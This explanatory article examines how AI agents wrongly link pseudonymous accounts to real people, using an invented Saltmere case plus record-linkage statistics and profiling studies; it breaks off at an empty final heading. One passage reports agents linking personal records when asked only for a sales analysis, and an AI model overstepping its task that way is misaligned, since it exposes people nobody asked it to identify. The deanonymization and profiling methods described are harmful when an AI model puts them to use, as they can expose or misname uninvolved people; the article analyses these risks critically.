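# Wrong identifications when AI agents link online accounts to real people

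## What it means to link an account to a person

Many people write online through *pseudonymous accounts*, under names that do not reveal who they are. A *link* is a claim that such an account belongs to a named person, or that two accounts belong to the same person. Human investigators have long made these claims by hand, and AI agents can now make them too. An *agent* here is a language model that searches, reads and decides its next step with little human direction. It can work out from an account's posts what sort of person might have written them, search the web for people who fit, and return a name with a written case for it, but sometimes the name is that of someone else.

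*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests three of the several directions a link can take. Someone who wants to expose an account's holder starts from the account. A stalker may start from a known victim and look for accounts she keeps under other names. Someone else may only want to establish that two accounts belong to the same person, without learning who that is.

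Statisticians faced a version of this problem before the web existed. *Record linkage* means deciding which records in different files, such as a hospital's patient list and a register of deaths, describe the same person. These files usually share fields such as surname or date of birth. *Deanonymization* means identifying the person behind data or an account when the name has been removed or withheld. In the best-known case, from 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Both sets consisted of films and scores, so the two researchers could compare them column by column.

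Posts written in ordinary prose don list a person's traits in separate fields, so someone first has to infer them. Guessing a person's job, age or city from what they write is called *attribute inference*. Du, Li and colleagues, in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, describe the automated form as a threat to pseudonymity even before anyone attaches a name. Inference complicates linking because an agent has to compare a recorded profession with a guessed one, whereas a hospital clerk compares two recorded dates of birth.

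The other side of the comparison comes from *OSINT* (open-source intelligence), which is investigation using publicly available material such as staff pages, conference programmes, company registers and old news. It often produces a *dossier*, a file of claims about one person compiled from many sources. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes dossiers about consenting volunteers. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and twelve photographs, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article about the study in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿.

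The claims in a dossier have to be checked in different ways. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a source states outright, facts that a model infers from the context of one source, and facts that an agent assembles from several sources. A reader can confirm a stated fact, such as an email address, by opening the staff page that lists it, but an assembled fact doesn't appear on any page, so a reader who doubts it has to redo the reasoning.

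### Who links accounts, and why

Different groups want to link accounts to people. Reporters want to know who runs influential anonymous accounts. *Habibi Unmasked* (Goldberg, 2026) presents an interview on how Dan Evans, for the British outlet Byline Times, identified the man behind one such social media account. Police and prosecutors want to identify suspects or, their critics say, dissenters. *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reported that US federal prosecutors had issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms including Bluesky, X and Meta, seeking the identities of pseudonymous critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Prosecutors don't need AI to subpoena the information a platform already holds about an account, whereas an agent works from outside the platform and has to infer who the person is.

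Chen and colleagues list both commercial and malicious motives for linking accounts to people. Headhunters screen job candidates in bulk, and platforms add outside data to user profiles to improve recommendations. Others collect personal details to publish them, harass the person or write a convincing scam email. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud check in which a shop asks an agent to compare anonymous reviews with purchase records to find out whether the reviewers are real buyers. In the paper's tests, agents sometimes linked records even when the user had asked only for a sales analysis.

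Linking accounts to people used to be rare because it took so much labour. Lawyers and privacy researchers use the term *practical obscurity* for the protection people have when finding and joining the scattered facts about them takes too much work. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to run their agent. At that price, a search that was once worthwhile only for an important target can be run on thousands of unimportant ones, and each search could wrongly name an uninvolved person.

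### An invented case

Suppose someone posts about tides and bridge repair in the port city of Saltmere under the account name *ebbtable*. They complain about night closures on the old swing bridge, explain why replacing a bearing has taken longer than planned, and note most mornings how far the water has dropped below the harbour wall. In one post, they accuse the port authority of hiding cracks in the bridge. A manager at the port asks an AI agent to find out who runs the account.

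The agent proposes Nora Velmarsh, a structural engineer who lives in Saltmere and has never heard of ebbtable. The real author is someone else, who has no staff page or professional profile and nothing on the public web connecting them with bridges. The city, the account and the people are invented.

### Five steps at which an error can enter

Researchers divide the work in similar ways. Lermen and colleagues call the four stages of their pipeline extract, search, reason and calibrate. Ko and colleagues describe an agent that reads an anonymous search history, infers a coarse profile, narrows a large pool of people to a few and then looks for evidence that one of them is the searcher. Both accounts end roughly when the system produces a name. In practice, someone then uses the name, which adds a fifth step.

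The agent begins by inferring traits. The person posting as ebbtable knows about bridge bearings, so the agent records "civil or structural engineer". But a deckhand on the works barge, a retired welder or a commuter who reads council minutes could write the same posts. A wrong trait does more damage than a missing one, because the agent will then search among the wrong people.

Next, the agent looks for a match in a *candidate pool*, a set of people or accounts. On the open web, it has to build that pool itself. It can easily find engineers who speak at conferences, but not most deckhands. In the main experiments of Lermen and colleagues, the pool is fixed and always contains the right answer, but a pool built from a web search may not. If the person behind ebbtable is missing from the pool, the agent can't identify them correctly, however carefully it reasons about the people in it.

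The agent then chooses the candidate who fits best. Velmarsh once gave a public talk on bridge bearings and crews on a friend's sailing boat, and none of the other engineers in the pool fits as well. She is therefore the best candidate in the pool, but that doesn't establish that she wrote the posts. Lermen and colleagues encountered this problem when they ranked candidates by how closely machine-made summaries of their posts resembled the target's. The ranking narrowed the pool well but did not reliably identify the right person, so they added another model to compare the leading candidates.

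After choosing a match, the agent either states how sure it is or fails to. In the pipeline of Lermen and colleagues, a model can give its proposed match a confidence score, and a match that scores below a chosen threshold counts as no answer. Ko and colleagues define the output of linking as an "identity hypothesis" and the evidence for it, without a measure of confidence. For Velmarsh, the harm could come from an agent calling a match "90% likely" when 20% would have been fair, or from it giving a name with no figure at all.

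The last step is to compile the file and pass it on. The agent adds Velmarsh's employer, her part of town and a photograph from the sailing club, and it puts ebbtable's posts under her name, including the accusation about the cracks. The manager forwards a summary to a colleague. The file looks well researched because everything in it is true of Velmarsh except the claim that the account is hers.

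### Missed links and wrong links

A *missed link* occurs when an agent fails to name an account holder it could have found. This can be a loss for someone who is being harassed through an anonymous account and still doesn't know who is responsible. But when the agent returns no name, the person who asked at least knows that the question is still open.

A *wrong link*, or false match, treats two different people as one, so posts are attributed to someone who never wrote them. Velmarsh wrote nothing under a pseudonym, so being more careful about what she wrote could not have prevented the link. She may never learn that the file exists. Dossiers about people who have no part in making them already exist on a large scale. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Meta's personal assistant Muse updates its files hourly on its users and the people they mention,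 including people who do not use Muse. Muse is not unmasking accounts, but the controls a Meta spokesperson described to TIME are for users, and a person who appears only in somebody else's file has no obvious way to find a mistake there.

One answer can involve both errors. If the true author had been in the pool, naming Velmarsh would have wrongly identified her and also missed the true author.

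A table of invented counts illustrates the usual measures. A tester who knows who holds each account runs an agent on 200 accounts. The holder is in the candidate pool for only half of them.

| | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder in the pool | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Holder not in the pool | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All accounts | 60 | 20 | 120 | 200 |

*Precision* is the share of an agent's identifications that are correct. The agent named someone 80 times and was right 60 times, so its precision is 75%. *Recall* is the share of identifiable people whom the agent correctly identified. It correctly identified 60 of the 100 identifiable people, so its recall is 60%. *Abstention* means declining to name anyone. The agent abstained 120 times, and in 90 of those cases abstaining was the only right answer.

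The *match prior* is the probability, before anyone weighs any evidence, that a match is there to be found. Here it is 100 out of 200, or 50%. Its effect on precision is easy to underestimate. Lermen and colleagues express it with three rates: T, the share of findable holders whom the agent names correctly; M, the share of findable holders for whom it names the wrong person; and F, the share of unfindable holders for whom it names anyone at all. With π for the match prior,

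precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

In the table, T is 60%, and M and F are 10% each. If the same agent, with the same three rates, works through 1,000 accounts of which only 100 have a holder in the pool, it still identifies 60 of those holders correctly and names the wrong person for 10. For the 900 accounts with no match, it gives another 90 names, all wrong. Precision drops from 75% to 37.5%, while recall stays at 60%. Lermen and colleagues set the match prior at 100% in most of their experiments, which they call the best case. The manager's question about ebbtable is at the other extreme, where any name the agent gives is wrong.

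*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the agent marked 40 of its 80 names as "90% sure". If about 36 of the 40 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level, and if only 30 are, it is overconfident. Lermen and colleagues use "calibrate" in another sense, to mean choosing the score above which their system will guess. The distinction matters because scores that rank likely matches above unlikely ones can give a useful threshold even when only three in four matches scored 0.9 are correct.

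### Harm from correct links

A correct link can also do serious damage. Ko and colleagues point out that putting a name on a search history ties that person to its queries about illness, debt, legal trouble or a family crisis. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built worked out one volunteer's home address from his email domain. It also used the dates of another volunteer's relationships to expose an affair he had thought well hidden. 爱范儿 reports that 27% of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers saw a possibility of serious harm to themselves or people close to them. The users suing over the US subpoenas call the unmasking itself retaliation for protected speech, while Robinson quotes an official statement that denies any attempt to suppress speech. An accurate agent is more dangerous than an inaccurate one for activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers, whom Lermen and colleagues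 single out as dependent on anonymity.

Wrong links still need separate treatment because they raise a question of fact. Reasonable people will disagree about whether anyone should look for the author of ebbtable, since that depends on the purpose of the search and on what exposure would do to the author. But whether the evidence supports the name Velmarsh is a factual matter. Greater accuracy makes the harm from correct links worse, but it would help protect Velmarsh from being wrongly named. An editor's public-interest reason for unmasking the account, however strong, doesn't justify printing her name.

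## Inferring personal traits from posts

The first step towards naming an account's holder is to infer traits from the posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about always getting stuck at a junction on their commute, waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 concluded that the user came from Melbourne, because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre used particularly there.

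To infer where a writer lives from a term in a post, the model first connects the term with a city, using associations it learned from its training text. It then connects the city with the writer because the post mentions a commute. Either step can fail. For example, someone who commutes in Melbourne during a three-month contract may live in Perth. Models can also infer traits from conversations about other subjects. Du and colleagues describe a user who reveals something about his height by worrying about whether he will fit into a Miata, a small sports car.

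Language models can still infer personal traits after the obvious details are deleted from posts. When Staab and colleagues ran users' comments through a commercial tool that masks place names, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%. The masked comments still contained regional phrases and references to local habits.

### Four kinds of claim

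A list of inferred traits can mix things a person wrote with things a model made up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, sort claims about a person into four kinds, according to the evidence for them:

- A *grounded* claim restates what the person wrote. Someone who posts that they went rock climbing and found it amazing enjoys rock climbing.
- A *reasonable* inference goes one common-sense step further. Someone still watching a series at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
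- A *stereotype* fills a gap with what is typical of a group. A model that knows someone is a software engineer adds that their flat is modern and functional.
- A *fabricated* claim has no basis in the evidence. A model that knows only about the climbing and a pet cat adds that the person wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure.

The labels show whether a person's posts support a claim, not whether the claim is true. The engineer may well have a modern flat, but the claim is still a stereotype because nothing they wrote supports it. A grounded claim can be false if the person was lying. Stereotypes also make a description look more detailed than it is. If an agent infers the flat from the job and then finds an engineer with a modern flat, it has matched only one clue, the job. According to Sun and colleagues, models make mistakes most often when telling a reasonable inference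 from a stereotype.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Most later work on trait inference by general-purpose language models builds on a study by Staab and colleagues. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and tested nine models on eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income.

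The authors counted a model's guess as correct if it matched their reading of the profile, which they did not check with the Reddit users. For each trait they could infer, they noted how certain they were and how hard it had been to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from, which the models could not, and they could use a search engine for difficult cases. This is a sensible way to test whether a model reads as well as a careful person. But a user who misled the authors would probably mislead the model too, and the test would count the shared mistake as correct.

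The authors also scored only the traits they were at least "quite certain" about, which came to 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight traits for each of 520 profiles). For the rest, they had recorded either nothing or a doubtful guess, so a model could not lose points by inventing an answer. An agent working on an unfamiliar account isn't told which traits the posts support. Many of the scored traits were also easy. The authors had put 872 of their original 1,184 labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

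The profiles contained personal data, so Staab and colleagues didn't publish them. Some of the same researchers built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024). They gave language models 300 invented identities and had them write 7,823 comments to each other in simulated Reddit threads. Because the researchers had invented the people, they knew each person's true age, job and city. GPT-4 correctly inferred personal traits from the comments 76% of the time.

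The researchers behind SynthPAI told the commenting models to hint at their traits without stating them, which makes the test harder than ordinary Reddit, where people sometimes give their age and city. But they also made it easier by removing misleading cases. The traits a human reviewer inferred from the comments matched the invented profiles 83% of the time, and the researchers kept only those that matched. The discarded cases, which the reviewer got wrong, are the ones most likely to lead an agent to identify the wrong person.

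Du and colleagues improved on these results with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. The first plans the next step, and the second fetches posts, ten at a time. The third extracts traits, each with its evidence, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and up to three possible values. The fourth merges the new traits into the existing profile and tries to resolve contradictions. With GPT-4, it raised accuracy on SynthPAI from 73.9% to 95.4% for occupation and from 66.7% to 75.6% for income.

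Du and colleagues used three different standards to check the traits inferred from real accounts. On Reddit, they profiled 250 very active users, and two of them checked a sample of 1,000 traits. Every trait with a confidence score of 4 or 5 passed, and these made up 98% of the sample. As in the work of Staab and colleagues, this check establishes that readers find the traits in the posts, but not that the traits are true of the users. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true answers for the Reddit accounts.

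For their second standard, Du and colleagues took the 100 most-followed individuals on Twitter and had GPT-4 judge whether each inferred trait matched its information about the named celebrity. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 89%, depending on the model doing the profiling. Finally, for 120 privacy researchers and PhD students who tweet under their own names, they checked the traits against homepages and professional profiles. Accuracy was between 83% and 91%. This is the most independent check of the three, but it involves people who discuss their work openly. Du and colleagues credit the researchers' formal, explicit style for some of the accuracy, and someone who chose a pseudonym to complain about an employer has good reason to write differently.

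### Claims the posts do not support

These tests mostly measure whether a model can find a trait when the text contains evidence of it. Sun and colleagues tested what models add when they have very little evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 traits. A model gets three facts about one person, typically a job and a hobby or two, and then does six tasks: write a dating profile, write a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend trip, choose a birthday present, describe the person's home and guess what stresses them most. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the tested models, then split the answers into separate claims and sorted them into the four kinds. A human annotator independently labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim had support.

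Twelve models produced 143,616 claims. On average, 41.6% were stereotyped or fabricated, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of these unsupported claims were fabrications. The share of unsupported claims varied more by task than by model. It was 27.0% when models chose a present, which they could base on a stated hobby, and 57.8% when they described a home. It was also high for letters of recommendation, at 48.2%, because such letters are expected to praise specific achievements and the models had no information about any.

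Those rates don't carry over directly to profiling. A model told to describe a home it has no information about can do little but invent one, and an active account offers far more than three facts. Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list what they could infer about each person, with a reason for each item. The same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. This task is much closer to what AutoProfiler's extracting agent does, so the low figures are a better guide to the accuracy of a plain list of traits. The high figures are more relevant when an agent turns the list into a written portrait, since writers are expected to fill the gaps in a biography.

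Models infer more doubtful traits from real text than from invented text, even when the request is plain. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract lasting traits from people's conversations with chatbots and from three synthetic datasets. They then asked paid annotators whether the conversations supported each trait. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the traits from real conversations compared with the synthetic ones, but they often disagreed with one another, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the traits the annotators were unsure about, and it classified 53.9% of them as overgeneralizations. For example, the model had concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French.

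Having a model review its own claims helps only to a limited extent. After each MirageBench task, the model classified the claims it had made. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, compared with 48.7% according to the judge. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58.2% and 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60 (−1 would mean exactly reversed rankings). This is weak evidence, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. Self-review was more useful within a single model, as most models could separate their worse answers from their better ones moderately well. It makes sense to use a model's self-review to decide which of its claims to check, but not to choose a model because it reports few errors.

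Unsupported claims can also accumulate over a conversation. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had each model keep a written memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits after the first round to 125 after the last, and the model removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers had told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which partly explains the growth. But they found no case in which a model removed an entry because a new message contradicted it.

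In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) report much better results. They profiled 14 cybersecurity professionals from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages and asked them to check the output. Of the 726 facts that the system extracted, such as jobs and degrees, the participants marked 711 as correct, a precision of 97.9%. They also rated its inferred traits 4.73 out of 5 on average. The models' confidence ratings averaged 4.05, which Casoria and Romano interpret as underconfidence.

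That comparison is loose. Participants rated how far they agreed with a description of themselves, and people easily agree with broad accounts of their own communication style or career. The system also knew whose pages it was reading, and people use LinkedIn to state their jobs and qualifications. The study is good evidence that models rarely misreport facts that a page states outright, but much weaker evidence that they correctly infer traits from a pseudonymous account.

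### Judging age from style

Sometimes the only evidence for a trait is the way someone writes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer's age and gender. The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote cautiously and formally, while the oldest joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

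Claude Fable 5 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 8% of trials, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 90%. Three of the six models performed about as well overall as random guessing, although their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. Results were worse when Lee withheld the three ages and asked for an open estimate, which is what a profiling agent has to produce. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was a range that included 17 or a single figure within three years of it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct in a third of trials, and three models never were.

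Lee chose these texts because their style didn't match the writers' ages, and three texts on one topic can't establish how often such mistakes happen. They do show that a model that does well on typical writers can misread an unusual one. Background information can also reduce accuracy. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy across the three texts fell from 94% to 69%. The models' confidence didn't identify the mistakes either. Only one model was more confident when it was right, and only slightly, while three were more confident when they were wrong.

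### Why a trait is less certain than its score

Some accuracy figures count a trait as correct if any of several guesses is right. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses per trait, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 85.5% for the first guess to 95.2% when any of the three could count. The higher figure helps show whether a model was close, but an agent has to choose what to search for. Three guesses for each of three traits make 27 possible descriptions, at most one of which is entirely right. If the agent keeps only its first guesses, all three have to be right. GPT-4's first-guess accuracy was 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 71.6% for occupation. If errors in the three traits were independent, the whole description would be right only about 48% of the time (0.862 × 0.783 × 0.716).

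People also write things about themselves that aren't true. A thirty-year-old may jokingly complain about "young people today", and Du and colleagues mention that a user might discuss life in Seattle like a local without having lived there. SynthPAI is a poor test of this because its invented users had instructions to write comments that reflected their profiles. A reader who checks a trait against a real account's posts can spot an obvious joke but not a consistent pretence.

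Role-play and quotation cause a different mistake, in which the model treats words that aren't about the account holder as if they were. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 16.1% of the traits that annotators were unsure about came from treating the content of a task as a fact about the user. One user had asked for help with a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. On a forum, a model could make the same mistake with a character in a story, a song lyric or a paragraph pasted from someone else's post.

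If two people share an account, an agent may combine their traits into a profile that matches neither of them. In the nearest test of this, Du and colleagues replaced 10% of each SynthPAI user's comments with comments from other users, and AutoProfiler's accuracy dropped only slightly. This suggests that a few stray comments do little harm, but the replacements came from users picked at random, so they were unlikely to point consistently to any one person. A couple who share an account might each write half the posts. Both sets of traits would then recur, and the agent that resolves contradictions could easily keep one partner's job and the other's age.

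Finally, a trait may have been true when the person posted about it but no longer be true. Du and colleagues collected only five months of Reddit activity, which leaves little time for anyone to move house or change jobs, but the accounts that people want to unmask may go back ten years. Even with named profiles, which their owners have a reason to update, four of the 14 participants in Casoria and Romano's study complained of outdated content.

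### The traits inferred for ebbtable

In the invented case, suppose the agent reads ebbtable's posts and records four traits.

| Recorded trait | Basis in the posts | Kind of claim | True of the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the swing bridge at night | Complaints about being held up by night closures | Grounded | Yes |
| Lives in or near Saltmere | Notes on the water level at the harbour wall most mornings | Reasonable | Yes |
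| Spends time on boats | An interest in tides | Stereotype | Yes |
| Works as a civil or structural engineer | An explanation of why the bearing is late | Stereotype | No |

The author is a deckhand on the works barge who heard the site engineer explain the delay one morning and repeated the explanation online that evening. The agent had assumed the author worked in the profession where such knowledge is most common. Its inference from tides to boats was equally weak but happened to be correct.

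The agent had also listed "member of the repair crew" as its third guess for the occupation. A test that accepts any of three guesses would count this as a success, but the agent searches with its first guess, so it looks for engineers.

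## Weighing whether two records belong to one person

An agent that has inferred a city, an employer and a hobby from someone's posts can often find a person who fits all three. The match is stronger evidence if few other people would fit as well. Statisticians worked out how to weigh such matches in official records long before anyone applied the method to online accounts. In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues described a way to link birth, marriage and other vital records by computer, in which a shared surname counted for more if it was rare. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the idea into a general theory in 1969, and many record linkage programs still use it.

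### The Fellegi–Sunter method

The method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is usually below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which depends mostly on how common the value is.

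If the field agrees, the *likelihood ratio* is m/u, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if the link is right than if it is wrong. If the field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). For example, a patient's sex recorded in two hospital files might have m = 0.99 and u = 0.5. Agreement then only roughly doubles the odds of a match, because two strangers would agree half the time, but disagreement divides the odds by 50.

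Ratios from separate fields multiply, so Fellegi and Sunter took their logarithms, which can be added instead. A field that agrees gets a weight of log₂(m/u), and a field that disagrees gets a weight of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)). Each additional bit of weight doubles the odds of a match.

They then set two thresholds for the total. Pairs above the upper threshold count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on false matches and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review. The pipeline of Lermen and colleagues has a single threshold, so it has no middle band for a person to review.

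### The evidence about Nora Velmarsh

Suppose the pool in the ebbtable case is the million adults in the region around Saltmere, including the author. The agent has also concluded from the posts about the bearing that the author works for the engineering firm running the repair. Nora Velmarsh lives in Saltmere, works for that firm and sails.

| Field | m | u | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
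| City agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Employer agrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | 800 | 9.6 |
| Hobby agrees | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 3.3 |
| All three agree | 0.36 | 0.0000005 | 720,000 | 19.5 |

In hospital records, m is below 1 mostly because of clerical errors. Here, the agent's wrong guesses about the author and missing information about people on the web also lower it. The hobby has the lowest m because many people who sail never mention it on a public page.

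The three agreements are 720,000 times more probable if Velmarsh wrote the posts than if she didn't. Before the agent looked at any evidence, she was one of a million candidates, so the odds that she wrote the posts were 1 to 999,999. Multiplying by 720,000 raises those odds to about 0.72 to 1, a probability of about 42%. Readers can easily mistake the 720,000 itself for the odds that she wrote the posts, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

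Counting people gives the same answer. The three values of u multiply to one in two million, so a pool of a million strangers should contain an average of 0.5 people who live in Saltmere, work for the firm and sail. The three values of m multiply to 0.36, the chance that the true author matches on all three. The author's share of the expected matches is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.5), or 42%.

Now suppose ebbtable once mentioned leaving school in the year the old ferry stopped running. The agent works out a birth year from this, and Velmarsh's professional profile implies a different one. With m = 0.95 and u = 0.05, the disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, so it divides the odds by 19. The probability falls from 42% to about 4%. An agent that looked only for traits Velmarsh shares with the author would not have compared the birth years.

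If the port accepted links above 95% and discarded those below 5%, the thresholds for this pool would be about 24.2 and 15.7 bits. The three agreements total 19.5 bits, so on those alone the pair would go to a human reviewer. The conflicting birth year subtracts 4.2 bits, leaving 15.3, so the pair would be discarded.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent, meaning that among strangers, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. The firm employs 1,000 of the million people in the pool, and 1% of the pool lives in Saltmere, so multiplying the ratios implies that only ten of the firm's employees live there. If the firm has its head office in Saltmere, 500 might. A stranger is then 50 times more likely to match on both city and employer, and the probability that Velmarsh is the author falls from 42%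 to 1.4%, even without the birth year. Sailing is probably more common in a port too. If a fifth of the firm's Saltmere staff sail, the probability is below 0.4%. Two web pages that copy the same biography are a more extreme case, because the second page adds no evidence.

Using one u for a whole field can also mislead, because some values in the field are much more common than others. If m is 0.9, a match on a surname that one person in 200 has gives a likelihood ratio of 180, while a match on one that only one person in 50,000 has gives a ratio of 45,000. A pseudonymous account has no surname to compare, but names matter once the agent has a candidate and starts collecting pages about her. Some of those pages may be about a *namesake*, a different person with the same or nearly the same name.

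The 42% also depends on the assumption that the author is in the pool. If there is only an even chance of that, it falls to about 26%. The agent makes a much larger error if it ignores how it found its candidates. Suppose it finds 40 engineers through staff pages and conference programmes, and treats them as the whole pool. The starting odds become 1 to 39, and the same three agreements now give Velmarsh a probability above 99.99%. Statisticians narrow pools in a similar way, called *blocking*, by comparing only records that already agree on a field such as postcode. This legitimately raises the starting odds when most of the excluded pairs are non-matches. But the true match may be among the excluded pairs, and the field used for blocking can't count again as evidence, since all the remaining pairs agree on it.

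Finally, people often treat a rare combination of traits as a unique one. A description that fits one person in two million has about a 39% chance of fitting at least one stranger in a pool of one million. Even if the agent checked the whole pool and found that only Velmarsh had all three traits, the probability that Velmarsh is the author would rise only to about 53%, because the true author fails to match on at least one of the three fields 64% of the time.

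The same caution applies to the well-known rule of thumb that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person among the world's population, which Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) note in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their earlier work. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers allow about 8.6 billion combinations, slightly more than the number of people alive. But a total weight of 33 bits in the Fellegi–Sunter calculation would bring one candidate out of eight billion only to roughly even odds.

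### How many people are unique

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from 1990 census data that sex, five-digit ZIP code and full date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. This is the best-known figure about unique combinations, and researchers still quote it, including Lermen and colleagues in 2026.

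Sweeney's estimate is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't fully explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected it was partly due to the 1990 data, whose ZIP code tables grouped ages into five-year bands. In his results for 2000, the share of people who are unique depends heavily on knowing the exact date of birth.

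| Known besides sex | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% unique | 0.0% unique |
| Year and month of birth | 4.2% unique | 0.2% unique |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% unique | 14.8% unique |

An agent reading posts usually has, at best, the details in the table's top row. It may infer roughly how old someone is and which city they live in, but people seldom post their full date of birth. In Golle's data, the typical person under 50 had the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth as about 200 people. The 87% figure therefore doesn't support an identification based on an estimated age and a city.

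This kind of matching can be very reliable when the data is exact and nobody has to guess it. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a test in which Sweeney tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data. About 579 of the 1,130 volunteers her team reviewed had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney named 241 of them by comparing these details with voter rolls and other public records, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted.

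### The Netflix Prize attack

Film ratings work differently because a single rating reveals little about who someone is, but each person leaves many. In 2006, Netflix released ratings from 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that subscriber's record.

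Their algorithm scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates match the known ones. It weights each film by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. This heuristic follows the same idea as the Fellegi–Sunter weights, under which the rarer film would count about five times as much as the other.

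The algorithm names the best-scoring record only if its score beats the second-best by at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise, it reports no match. This rule guards against choosing a record merely because it ranks first, since some record always will.

Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. To test the gap rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov removed the right record and ran the search again. Given enough ratings, the algorithm usually returned no match.

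In those experiments, the known ratings came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. Matches to a separate source are harder to check. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users with the Netflix data and found two apparent matches. The best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the second-best for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly all the others the gap was at most 2. Gaps that large are strong evidence, but the researchers had no list of true identities to confirm the matches. They did find two acquaintances in the data, using rating histories that the acquaintances had supplied from their own accounts.

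For the same reason, relying on the gap rule is risky in the ebbtable case. Velmarsh passes it, since none of the other engineers in the pool fits nearly as well. When the right record was missing from the Netflix data, the rule worked because most subscribers' viewing histories had no close counterpart there, so a wrong record seldom stood out. Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, but Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that if close counterparts are rare in a random sample, they are almost certainly rare in the full set too. A pool that an agent assembles from web searches isn't a random sample, because it leaves out engineers who don't give talks, even if they closely resemble colleagues who do.

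The Netflix method also does not transfer easily to prose. When Lermen and colleagues adapted it to link accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, it found only 0.1% of the matches at 99% precision.

### Matching profiles across whole networks

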